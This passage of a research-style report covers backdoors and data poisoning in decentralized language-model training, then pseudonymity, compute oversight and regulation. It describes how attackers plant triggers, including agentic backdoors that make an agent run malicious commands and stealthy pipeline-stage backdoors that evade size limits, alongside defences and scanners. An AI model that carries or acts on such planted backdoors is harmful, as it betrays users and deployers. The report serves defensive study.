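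Pairing also checks only the merging, so if a hostile peer uploads harmful parameters, both members of every pair will average them in correctly and agree on the result. Quinque and colleagues note that a robust rule could replace the plain average. The design would still need checks on activations, such as a validator that shadows a peer or CLASP's comparison of losses along different routes. It also depends on the central orchestrator to assign pairs honestly. The demonstration doesn't show how paired merging performs against real attackers, and neither does IOTA's failed launch, because Macrocosmos has not said what the attacks were.

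## Poisoned data and backdoors planted by participants

Sabotage makes a model worse, so somebody eventually notices it. A backdoored model works normally until its trigger appears in the input, so its developers may release it without knowing about the backdoor. An attacker can insert a backdoor into a jointly trained model in three ways.

An attacker can poison the shared data by posting poisoned pages on the public web or tampering with a text collection before the network uses it. Honest peers then train on the poisoned text as part of their assigned work. A malicious peer can also do its assigned work but mix in poisoned text of its own, or prepare a parameter change that contains the backdoor and add it to the update it uploads.

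An attacker can poison the shared data without joining the network. Covenant-72B trained mainly on DCLM, a public collection of web text, so any poison an attacker had planted in it would have reached data-centre developers who used it as well. Covenant's organisers converted the text to tokens in advance and hosted the files in cloud storage. Someone able to alter those files could have poisoned every peer's work. Publishing hashes of the files would let peers detect later changes, but not poison already in the files when they were hashed.

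### Why the earlier checks miss backdoors

| Route | LossScore | Limit on update size | Exact re-run of the prescribed work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned shared data | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Peer's own poisoned data | Passes if most of the text is ordinary | Passes | Fails, if a verifier re-runs that round |
| Altered update | Passes if the update still lowers the loss | Passes unless the change is oversized | Fails, if a verifier re-runs that round |

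The LossScore tests only performance on ordinary text, and a model can learn a response to a rare trigger without getting worse at that. If the validator's sample included a poisoned passage, the backdoored update would score higher, because it would predict that passage better than an honest update would. Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random data doesn't help detect the backdoor either, because the poisoner does train on its assigned slice.

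Limits on an update's size don't restrict its direction, which is also why small-deviation attacks are possible. Re-running a participant's work reveals secretly added text or a manual change only if the protocol prescribes the exact computation, which Gauntlet doesn't.

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a re-run designed to detect backdoors. The auditor repeats one training step on the batch that the trainer declared but updates only the model's last layers, which takes about 30% of the work of a full step. The paper tests this on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with at least 10% of the batch poisoned. Like any re-run, it can't detect poisoning if the trainer declares the poisoned batch.

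### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents for large models as for small ones. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

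The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. That is one poisoned document per billion tokens, so a validator's sample would almost never contain one.

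Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

If the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, a peer's small share of a run offers little protection. A peer that supplied a thousandth of Covenant-72B's text would have processed 1.1 billion tokens, about 2,600 times the number in the 250 poisoned documents. In Templar-1B, a peer could have included one such document in each of 250 rounds, which would have taken less than six hours and made up 0.4% of its default workload.

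Averaging peers' updates doesn't obviously change this. The merge divides each peer's update by the number of peers, but a data centre that processed all the peers' text in one large batch would dilute each document just as much. Covenant-72B's compression leaves most of each update out of the upload, but peers keep the remainder and add it to later uploads, so a weak signal may only be delayed.

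But nobody has tested this in an open network, and the number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poison when many poisoned examples shared a batch, which could happen if they all came from one peer. Their largest model was less than a fifth the size of Covenant-72B. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether it survived the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

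Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through that whole process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. All later training, including reinforcement learning, used clean data. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

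The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. The middle model did so on 51.9% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size).

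The amount of poison mattered much more here than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Complex behaviour may need far more poison. But even if it needed 0.1% of all the text in a run like Covenant-72B, a peer supplying a seventeenth of that text could provide enough by poisoning 1.7% of its own share.

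Clean fine-tuning seems to remove some kinds of poison better than others. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used posts in public web discussions to make models favour one name over another, without a trigger. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a 65-million-parameter model but under 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' backdoors were strongest in their largest model. The difference may arise because clean fine-tuning data provides many chances to correct a general preference but almost none to correct the response to a trigger it doesn't contain.

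### Altered updates

Backdoors planted by participants first became a major concern in federated learning. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that simply training on poisoned data worked badly, because averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution and the joint model soon forgot the rest. Their alternative, model replacement, scales up the attacker's update to offset the averaging, so that the attacker's model can replace the joint one in a single round.

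Limiting the size of each update stops a participant from using an oversized update to plant a backdoor. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes this defence and an attack that evades it by staying under the limit. Covenant-72B scales updates to their median length, which also blunts oversized updates but doesn't stop attacks that work without them.

In a pipeline, an attacker controls only some of the layers and sees neither the text nor the model's final output. Ersoy and colleagues showed that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages of four layers each, and the attacker controlled the second stage.

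Before the shared run, the attacker takes the public base model, freezes the other three stages, and trains its own stage so that the model answers harmful requests when a trigger word is present. The difference between the trained stage and the original is the backdoor. During the shared run, the attacker adds this difference to its stage in small portions while otherwise training normally.

The loss on held-out financial text hardly changed. Without the trigger, the model responded safely to about 80% of harmful requests, much the same as after fine-tuning with no attack. With the trigger, it responded safely to only 6%. The researchers then gave the finished model safety training on examples of good responses to harmful requests, and the backdoor still worked in just over 60% of cases. When the attacker had instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training removed the backdoor.

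This is strong evidence that holding a middle stage doesn't make a peer harmless, but it comes from one small model and one dataset. It also helped the attacker that it knew exactly where the model was split and that no honest peer held a copy of its stage. In a network like Pluralis-8B, the machines in a stage average their parameters, which would dilute the attacker's change. Pluralis-8B was also trained from scratch, so an attacker would have had no finished base model on which to prepare the backdoor. Nobody has reported testing *SENTINEL*'s monitoring against this attack.

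### Testing behaviour before merging

A network can also query each peer's model before accepting it. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 participants who each fine-tuned a language model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and averaged it with three neighbours' models. One participant poisoned 15% or 30% of its own examples so that its model refused any request containing a trigger word. After 24 rounds, its neighbours' models refused 48–63% of triggered requests, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example. In one set of runs, the backdoor had almost no visible effect for about ten rounds and then spread quickly.

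Their defence, CHORUS, runs two tests on each model that a participant receives:

- The receiver shows the model an example in which an arbitrary word leads to a refusal, then sends a request containing that word. A backdoored model copies the refusal more readily than a clean one. Everyone who received the model runs this test, and they decide by majority vote.
- The receivers collect phrases that the model tends to produce and check how much more likely each becomes after they show it as an example. A phrase the model has already memorised hardly changes, whereas it becomes much more likely in the receiver's own clean model.

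In the main setting, each test alone missed 8–10% of the attacker's models, but together they missed none. The neighbours' refusal rate fell to at most 2.2%, and CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest models.

The method made each run three to four times as long, and it needs most of every participant's neighbours to be honest. It also looks for only one kind of backdoor, a fixed refusal. Backdoors would be harder for a validator to detect in a pre-training run because a half-trained model doesn't yet follow instructions, and one round's update may contain only a small part of a backdoor.

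### Letting honest training wear a backdoor away

Models tend to lose behaviours that further training does not reinforce. When Souly and colleagues continued training backdoored models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened, but not predictably. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on this forgetting. The model's owner assigns each training step to one randomly chosen trainer and audits a small share of the steps. Let p be the chance that the chosen trainer is hostile and q = 1 − p the chance that it is honest. A backdoor needs τ hostile steps to start working. It survives π honest steps in a row, but the next honest step removes it.

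The researchers describe the contest as a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states record how many steps the attacker has completed towards installing the backdoor or, once it works, how many honest steps in a row have weakened it. Any hostile step restores a working backdoor to full strength. After a removal, the attacker is one hostile step short of reinstalling it. The average waiting times are:

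steps to remove = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p × q^(π+1))

steps to reinstall = 1/p, if honest steps leave the attacker's partial progress intact

steps to reinstall = 1/p^τ, if any honest step wipes out that progress

In the long run, the backdoor works for this share of the time:

share = steps to remove / (steps to remove + steps to reinstall)

Suppose τ = 2, π = 2 and half the trainers are hostile. Removing the backdoor takes three honest steps in a row, which takes 14 steps on average, just as it takes 14 flips of a fair coin on average to get three heads in a row. Reinstalling it takes two steps on average if partial progress survives and four if it doesn't. The backdoor therefore works about 88% of the time (14/16) in the first case and 78% (14/18) in the second.

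| Hostile share of steps | Steps to remove | Steps to reinstall | Share of the time the backdoor works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 14 | 2 to 4 | 78–88% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 to 25 | 16–49% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 10 to 100 | 4–27% |

Real backdoors can last much longer than this. In the researchers' image classifier, two hostile steps installed a backdoor that survived 27 honest steps. With those values and only 10% of steps hostile, the formulas give a backdoor that works 64–95% of the time, because 28 honest steps in a row are rare. Forgetting alone is therefore a weak defence, and the network has to rely mainly on the audits.

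The owner audits 10% of steps, and an audit detects a hostile step 90% of the time, so each hostile step has a 9% chance of being caught. When the owner catches one, it rejects the update and cuts the trainer's weight in the random draw by a fifth. Over time, the owner picks hostile trainers less often, and streaks of honest steps get longer.

The experiments trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10. The backdoor made the model mistake one type of object for another when an image contained a 3-by-3-pixel patch. Each run had 100 simulated trainers and lasted 10,000 steps.

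| Set-up | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trainer, no defence | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| Half the trainers hostile, no audits | 99.5% | 80.1% |
| Half the trainers hostile, 10% of steps audited | 7.2% | 80.1% |

The audits added less than 3% to the running time. But the researchers only simulated the audits' results, using the 90% detection rate from their earlier work on *PoTS*. That work used batches with at least 10% poisoned data, far more than the 0.4% in the Templar-1B example.

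The drop to 7.2% is also larger than the published rules seem to explain. If all trainers start with equal weight, hostile trainers should still be getting nearly a quarter of the steps after 10,000 steps, which is enough to keep a backdoor this durable working almost all the time. The defence evidently needs time to work, because in runs of only 1,000 steps with the same audit settings, the success rate of attacks stayed close to the maximum when half the network was hostile. The main result needs to be repeated independently.

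### Would this work in an open network?

The chain assumes that one trainer updates the model at a time, but Covenant-72B merged an average of 17 updates per round. If 10% of peers were hostile and the network chose them at random, 83% of rounds would include at least one hostile update, so a long streak of honest rounds would almost never happen. But the honest updates in each round would dilute the hostile ones. The chain has no state for a round that mixes hostile and honest updates, so its numbers can't be applied to Covenant-72B.

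The owner also has to keep the schedule secret and choose trainers at random. Covenant-72B's validator selected peers by score and announced its choice, so a poisoner who did good work could expect to take part in most rounds. A network could still keep secret which work it audits, if its rules allowed exact re-runs. Penalties apply to a key, which a penalized participant can replace.

The assumption that attackers don't know when training will end is the hardest to meet. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew could poison the last few steps, leaving no time for the model to forget the poisoned data. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B towards a target number of tokens, and the shrinking step size and late change in training text would have shown participants that the end was near.

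An organiser can respond by finishing the training on its own machines. Covenant's organisers did this when they fine-tuned the model on a further 14.8 billion tokens to make a chat version. The final phase of training is then honest, but the backdoors described by Hu and colleagues and by Ersoy and colleagues both survived clean training of this kind. No amount of honest work removes the effect of poison in the shared data either, because the honest peers themselves keep training on it.

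### Inspecting the finished model

Open networks usually publish their models' parameters, so anyone can look for backdoors afterwards. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on three common signs of a backdoor:

- The model tends to reproduce fragments of the text that taught it the backdoor.
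- Partial or misspelt versions of the trigger often work too.
- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable.

The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code.

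Microsoft's scanner fails if the model's outputs don't reveal the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) collected 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it. This isn't a full test of the scanner, because Microsoft prompts the model with the markers from its chat format, which may draw out more. But a few hundred poisoned documents among a trillion tokens could be even harder to recover than a backdoor added by fine-tuning.

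Other methods examine the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and that disabling some of these features suppressed the switch. However, the researchers knew the trigger, which an inspector normally wouldn't. Simple classifiers that weren't given the trigger have also detected when a backdoor was about to act, but in models that researchers had backdoored on purpose.

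A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor but does not rule one out. Hu and colleagues recommend also checking what a deployed agent does, for example by requiring approval for risky commands, because the attack requires the agent to run a malicious command whatever the trigger is.

Someone who finds a trigger can test it on saved checkpoints to see when the behaviour first appeared. Covenant's organisers published intermediate checkpoints, which would allow this. Tracing the backdoor to a peer would also require the individual updates from that period, which were stored in folders the peers controlled. If the poison came from the shared data, the updates would lead only to honest peers.

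## Pseudonymous wallets and the oversight of computing power

An investigator who traced a backdoor to one peer's update would find a key from that peer's wallet (the software that holds a participant's keys and tokens) instead of the peer's name. Rules on AI training usually assume that the authorities can identify the developer, that cloud companies know who rents their chips, and that someone can find out who carried out a training run. Open networks with pseudonymous wallets cast doubt on all three assumptions.

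### What a wallet reveals

Bittensor participants use a hotkey to sign everyday work and a coldkey to hold their tokens. The ledger publicly links each hotkey to its coldkey, so anyone can see when a peer registered, what scores it got, how much it earned and where it sent its tokens. The ledger doesn't contain the owner's name or location, or show whether two coldkeys belong to the same person.

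For this reason, the lower bound of 70 peers that Lidin and colleagues gave for Covenant-72B counts registrations, not people. Even with the full public record, the run's organisers don't know how many people trained the model.

The best-known way to link a wallet to a person is through an exchange, because anti-money-laundering law in the US and the EU requires exchanges to verify their customers. An exchange typically gives each customer a separate deposit address. If two wallets send tokens to the same deposit address, they almost certainly belong to the same customer, and a court order can reveal who that is. Many Covenant-72B peers probably needed an exchange to pay for rented chips, because most rental companies want ordinary money. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, renting eight B200 chips costs $768 a day, or about $70,000 for the whole run.

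Storage accounts are another way to trace peers. Each peer's Cloudflare folder linked its key to an account at a company that keeps billing details and connection records. A court order to Cloudflare might have produced leads on every peer in the run, although some of the billing details could be false.

Payments can also identify someone many years later. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins and pays them out to hide where they came from. Investigators linked its operator, Roman Sterlingov, to the service partly through payments made in 2011, a decade before his arrest. An appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Someone who never connects a wallet to their real name may still avoid identification, but the ledger keeps every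 payment, so a single mistake can be enough to identify a wallet's owner.

### Who knows the person renting the chips?

No general US law requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. According to a summary from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would need "Customer Identification Programs." Providers would also have to report foreign customers who might be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the reporting duty would apply even if a provider knew only that such training was highly probable, so it couldn't avoid reporting by deliberately not looking.

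The proposal has stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks rest on an older order and a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued that emergency in March, so the department could probably still finish the identity rules.

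In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF objected that the government had offered no clear public evidence that the checks were necessary or would work. It also warned that the checks could make the US government appear to interfere with foreign users of American cloud services.

The reporting duty would probably have missed open training networks anyway. Until the department chose its own definition, the revoked order covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on machines in a single data centre, so a run of any size spread across the internet would have been exempt.

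The government has instead attached customer checks to individual export licences for chips, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes for sales to China and the Middle East. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export controls previously did not, for the most part, cover renting out computing power, as BIS had advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014.

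Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the new rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP:

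TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

A B200 chip performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. It therefore takes about 333 chips, or 42 peers with eight chips each, to reach the threshold. If a single Chinese company had secretly rented 160 chips abroad and filled all 20 places in Covenant-72B's merge, it would have reached slightly less than half the threshold.

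The rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and copy data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether strangers' machines training one model would qualify. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to identify their largest customers, but a peer with eight chips isn't one of them. Even if every cloud company checked identities, each would see only a few customers with a few chips, and none would see the whole run.

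### How large was the run?

Another way to regulate AI is to set thresholds for the total computation used in training. The usual estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

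| Threshold | Operations | Covenant-72B's estimate as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4.8 |
| EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.048 |
| Revoked US order's interim test | 10²⁶ | 0.0048 |

Only a large error in the estimate would change any of these comparisons. Counting the work behind updates that the network rejected would raise the total to about 6.9 × 10²³.

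Pseudonymous participation makes it hard to tell who did the computing, but outsiders can still check the figure for how much was done, which they usually can't do for a private company's model. In a standard round, each peer processed 192 × 2,048 × 30 tokens, or about 11.8 million. Multiplying by 6,200 rounds and the average of 16.9 merged updates per round gives 1.24 trillion tokens, 12% above the reported total.

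To reach 10²⁵ operations in three months, a network would need about 350 peers with eight chips each, or 2,800 chips. Clark estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for leading models. He thinks distributed training could move power from single companies to a larger collective, but only if it catches up with those companies.

### Who would be the provider?

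The EU AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has others develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Covenant AI is the obvious candidate for Covenant-72B, because it organised the run and published the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, the coordinator is usually the provider when several parties develop a model together, although the Commission decides case by case. An ordinary peer is unlikely to qualify as a provider.

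Covenant AI released the model under an open licence, which exempts providers from most of the Act's documentation duties if the model poses no systemic risk. A provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Covenant AI can describe the text it assigned to peers, but Gauntlet doesn't stop them from adding their own, so the summary could be incomplete without anyone knowing.

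Legal responsibility for Teutonic-I is less clear-cut. Dendrite Holdings is a strong candidate because it markets the model, but 203 successive winners produced the versions that led to it, and they chose their own training data. A company in that position may be legally responsible for a model whose training data it cannot describe.

The hardest case would be a model that no identifiable organisation publishes. When every peer holds the whole model, any of them could post the final checkpoint under a pseudonym, and the provider would be known only by a wallet address. The first identifiable party might be a company that built a product on the model. Under the guidelines, such a company can count as the model's provider if the original developer has excluded the EU market. Nobody has tested whether the same would apply when the original developer cannot be found.

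If a run used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks and protect it against theft. Covenant-72B's design gives every peer a full copy of the model during training, so an organiser could not stop a peer from leaking it before the risk assessment was finished. Splitting the model among peers, as Pluralis does, would make leaks easier to prevent.

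### Sanctions and open protocols

The case of Tornado Cash tested whether a government can impose sanctions on software itself. Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning programs that nobody can alter, own or switch off. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that such programs aren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

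Courts have, however, convicted two of the software's developers. A Dutch court found Alexey Pertsev guilty of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

The appeals court's ruling offers little protection to today's training networks because people can still change them. Covenant AI adjusted its software and step sizes during the run, a validator chose which updates to merge, and three people hold the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor.

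Sanctions also prohibit Americans from paying listed people, whatever software they use. A network could block the wallet addresses that the Treasury publishes for some of those people, but a listed person can create a new wallet in seconds. It is unclear who makes the payment when a blockchain creates tokens and distributes them by formula. The payer could be the subnet's owner, the validators whose scores set the amounts, or, in the legal sense, nobody. No court appears to have decided this for a training network.

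### Whether a rule can bind anyone

Some people argue that pseudonymity leaves regulators with no one to hold to a rule. A regulator can fine a company, inspect its offices or take away its licence, but a pseudonymous peer has only its stake to lose and can come back under a new key. Regulating the company that coordinates a network may not be enough, since companies can leave. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, another developer took over its subnet within days.

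Others point out that large runs still depend on companies and people whom the authorities can identify. Covenant-72B had several of these:

| Who | What they could do | How a network could manage without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covenant AI | Change the rules, stop the run or withhold the model | Let another developer take over |
| The leading validator | Refuse updates from particular keys | Share the selection among validators |
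| Cloudflare | Disclose account records or close accounts | Use several storage companies or direct transfers |
| Companies renting out B200 machines | Identify customers or cut them off | Use machines that peers own |
| Exchanges | Identify sellers or freeze their funds | Trade directly or through exchanges that don't check identity |

The second view fits today's networks. The first is mainly a prediction about future networks that would replace everything in the table at once. Each replacement has a drawback. Direct transfers, for example, would expose peers to connections from strangers, and having validators share the selection of updates would require them to agree every round.

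Oversight also depends on the type of hardware. Eight B200 chips cost several hundred thousand dollars and come from few suppliers, so authorities could realistically keep track of buyers and large renters. They could not do the same for the consumer graphics cards that trained Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis needed a central service to admit contributors and its own machines to keep the run going. So far, large open runs have depended on either hardware or an operator that is easy to notice.

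These parties can be identified, but no one is necessarily checking them. Exchanges must verify their customers by law, but US cloud companies mostly don't have to, and neither has a duty to look for sabotage in a training run. An investigation would normally start after the harm had occurred, and would have to trace the harmful behaviour to an update, the update to a key, and the key to a person. The first step is probably the hardest, because peers can delete their old updates. Requiring the leading validator to keep copies would help without revealing anyone's name.

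### Reasons to allow pseudonyms

Pseudonyms protect honest contributors as well as cheats. Because the ledger is public, attaching a name to a wallet would show everyone how much that person earns and owns. Criminals have kidnapped people known to hold cryptocurrency, and someone with valuable chips at home has another reason to stay anonymous.

Identity checks would also exclude some people. China has banned cryptocurrency trading since 2021, so a contributor there could get into trouble if the state learned who they were. Others live under governments that might punish them for helping to train a model that answers political questions freely. Such governments would have an obvious reason to demand or steal the identity records. Some people have no documents that a foreign company would accept.

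These arguments are stronger for some networks than others. Few dissidents own the eight B200 chips that each Covenant-72B participant used, so pseudonymity there probably protected well-funded operators more than vulnerable individuals. A network that accepts gaming PCs would have a much stronger claim that it opens AI development to people excluded elsewhere.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

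Regulators and network designers face the same dilemma. Verified identities would make it much harder for one operator to pose as many participants, which would restore the honest majority that robust merging rules need, and would give investigators someone to question. But they would also end the pseudonymity that lets some honest people take part.

Tertulino and colleagues note that, under the credential scheme they built for hospitals, an attacker who wants a fake identity has to deceive or corrupt the issuer instead of just creating a key. The system also permanently records every admission and every accepted update, together with its sender. That record helps auditors of licensed hospitals, but someone hiding from their government would want to avoid it.

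A network may not need the name, however. It may need to know only that a contributor is a real person who hasn't already joined, or that they aren't on a sanctions list. A typical design uses zero-knowledge proofs and works like this:

1. An issuer checks a person's passport. The person creates a secret number and gives the issuer a hash of it, which the issuer adds to a public list.
2. To join a run, the person proves that they know the secret behind one of the hashes on the list, without revealing which one.
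3. They also submit a tag and prove that they calculated it correctly from the same secret:

tag = hash(secret number, name of the run)

4. The network accepts each tag only once.

A second key from the same person would produce the same tag, so the network would reject it. The person's tag would be different in another run, and nobody could connect the two. The issuer could add only people who aren't on the sanctions list and remove anyone who later appears on it.

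The choice of tag determines how long a ban lasts. If the tag depends on the name of the run, someone banned from one run for sabotage can join the next with a clean record. If the tag is the same everywhere, bans carry over between runs, but anyone can follow a contributor from run to run, and one mistake could expose their whole history. A compromise is to change the tag once a year.

Some designs let a court uncover a contributor's name. The contributor encrypts the name so that, for example, three of five independent trustees must cooperate to read it. The contributor also proves that the encrypted name matches the credential. This would let investigators identify a saboteur without publishing everyone's name. It would not protect a dissident from a hostile government that could pressure three of the trustees.

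Such credentials don't hide what happens after payment. If a contributor sends their earnings to an exchange, the exchange can connect their wallet to their name. Small networks also provide little anonymity, since an issuer that added only 70 people to the list in a month could guess who owned a new key.

In AI training, this is still mostly a proposal. Tertulino and colleagues released code for zero-knowledge membership proofs but didn't evaluate it, and neither Templar-1B nor Covenant-72B required such a credential.
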